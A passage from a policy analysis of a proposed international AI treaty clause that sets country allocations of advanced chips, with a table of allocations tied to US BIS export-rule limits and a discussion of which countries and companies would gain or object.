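5. *A supplier may end these duties on 12 months' notice.*

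The starting allocation, the 12-month lag, the chip counts and the security assessments come from the 2025 rule, and the 12 million TPP figure comes from the November 2026 rule. The duty to license, the inspection of suppliers, the review panel and the notice period are new.

BIS's own schedule shows how the second paragraph might have worked. The limit for an approved national company (NVEU) rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. Had the country allocation risen with it, the formula would have been

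allocation = 790 million × (company limit ÷ 633 million).

| Period | Allocation under the 2025 rule (H100s) | Rising allocation (million TPP) | Rising allocation (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 50,000 | 790 | 50,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 50,000 | 1,975 | 125,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 50,000 | 5,332.5 | 337,000 |
| 2027 | 50,000 | 6,320 | 400,000 |

The company limit grew eightfold, so the country allocation would have reached 6.32 billion TPP, or about 400,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost $10 billion. They would have filled G42's planned data centres, which had room for about 290,000 chips. But they would have provided only a third of the AI capacity that CSIS expected in Malaysia by 2027.

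The clause uses the clusters that parties declare, so it does not depend on BIS's forecast. The allocation would have reached 800,000 H100s if the largest cluster had grown 16-fold, or 200,000 if better methods had let developers stop at fourfold growth. The clause keeps a recipient's hardware in proportion to the leader's but does not address what either can do with it, so the treaty would still need a separate rule for dangerous training.

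A treaty to halt AI development would need much closer monitoring to use this clause, because 400,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed training limit in about 42 minutes.

### Who would gain and who would object

Data-centre companies in Malaysia, India and the UAE would gain most, because they could grow without relying on an American partner or special approval from the US government. Nvidia would also gain, if it had enough chips to sell. Poland, which was using fewer than 5,000 advanced chips in 2025, would benefit more from the right to be given reasons and a review than from a larger allocation.

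American officials would object to a duty to license because they would lose the discretion that helped them obtain Emirati investment and would have to open American data centres to inspection. They could also argue that larger allocations increase the harm from smuggling. If 1% of chips were smuggled out, a country with 400,000 would lose 4,000, compared with 500 for a country with 50,000. The clause partly addresses this objection by requiring inspections and chip counts for purchases under the allocation. The 2025 rule imposed such requirements mainly on approved companies.

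American cloud companies would lose part of their advantage over local competitors. Germany and Japan might object even more strongly, because they had unlimited access under the 2025 rule and would now have the same cap as Malaysia. Exempting them would restore the top tier. Equal allocations per country would again leave India at a disadvantage, but dividing chips by population would also favour China if it joined.

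It is uncertain how many recipients would accept inspections in return for more chips. The best evidence that they would is a single case, that of the UAE and its company G42. The UAE is rich, wanted an exceptionally large number of chips and had other reasons to stay close to Washington.

China's position would be the hardest to settle. As a certified party, it could claim 6.32 billion TPP, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. If it stayed outside the treaty, it could sell its own chips to countries that had failed certification or disliked the terms. O'Keefe left open whether to admit China, but warned that if China's chip industry succeeded, the framework would be seriously weaker without China. Scher and colleagues put China on the Executive Council from the start, which would give a country now under American chip controls a veto over how the treaty works.
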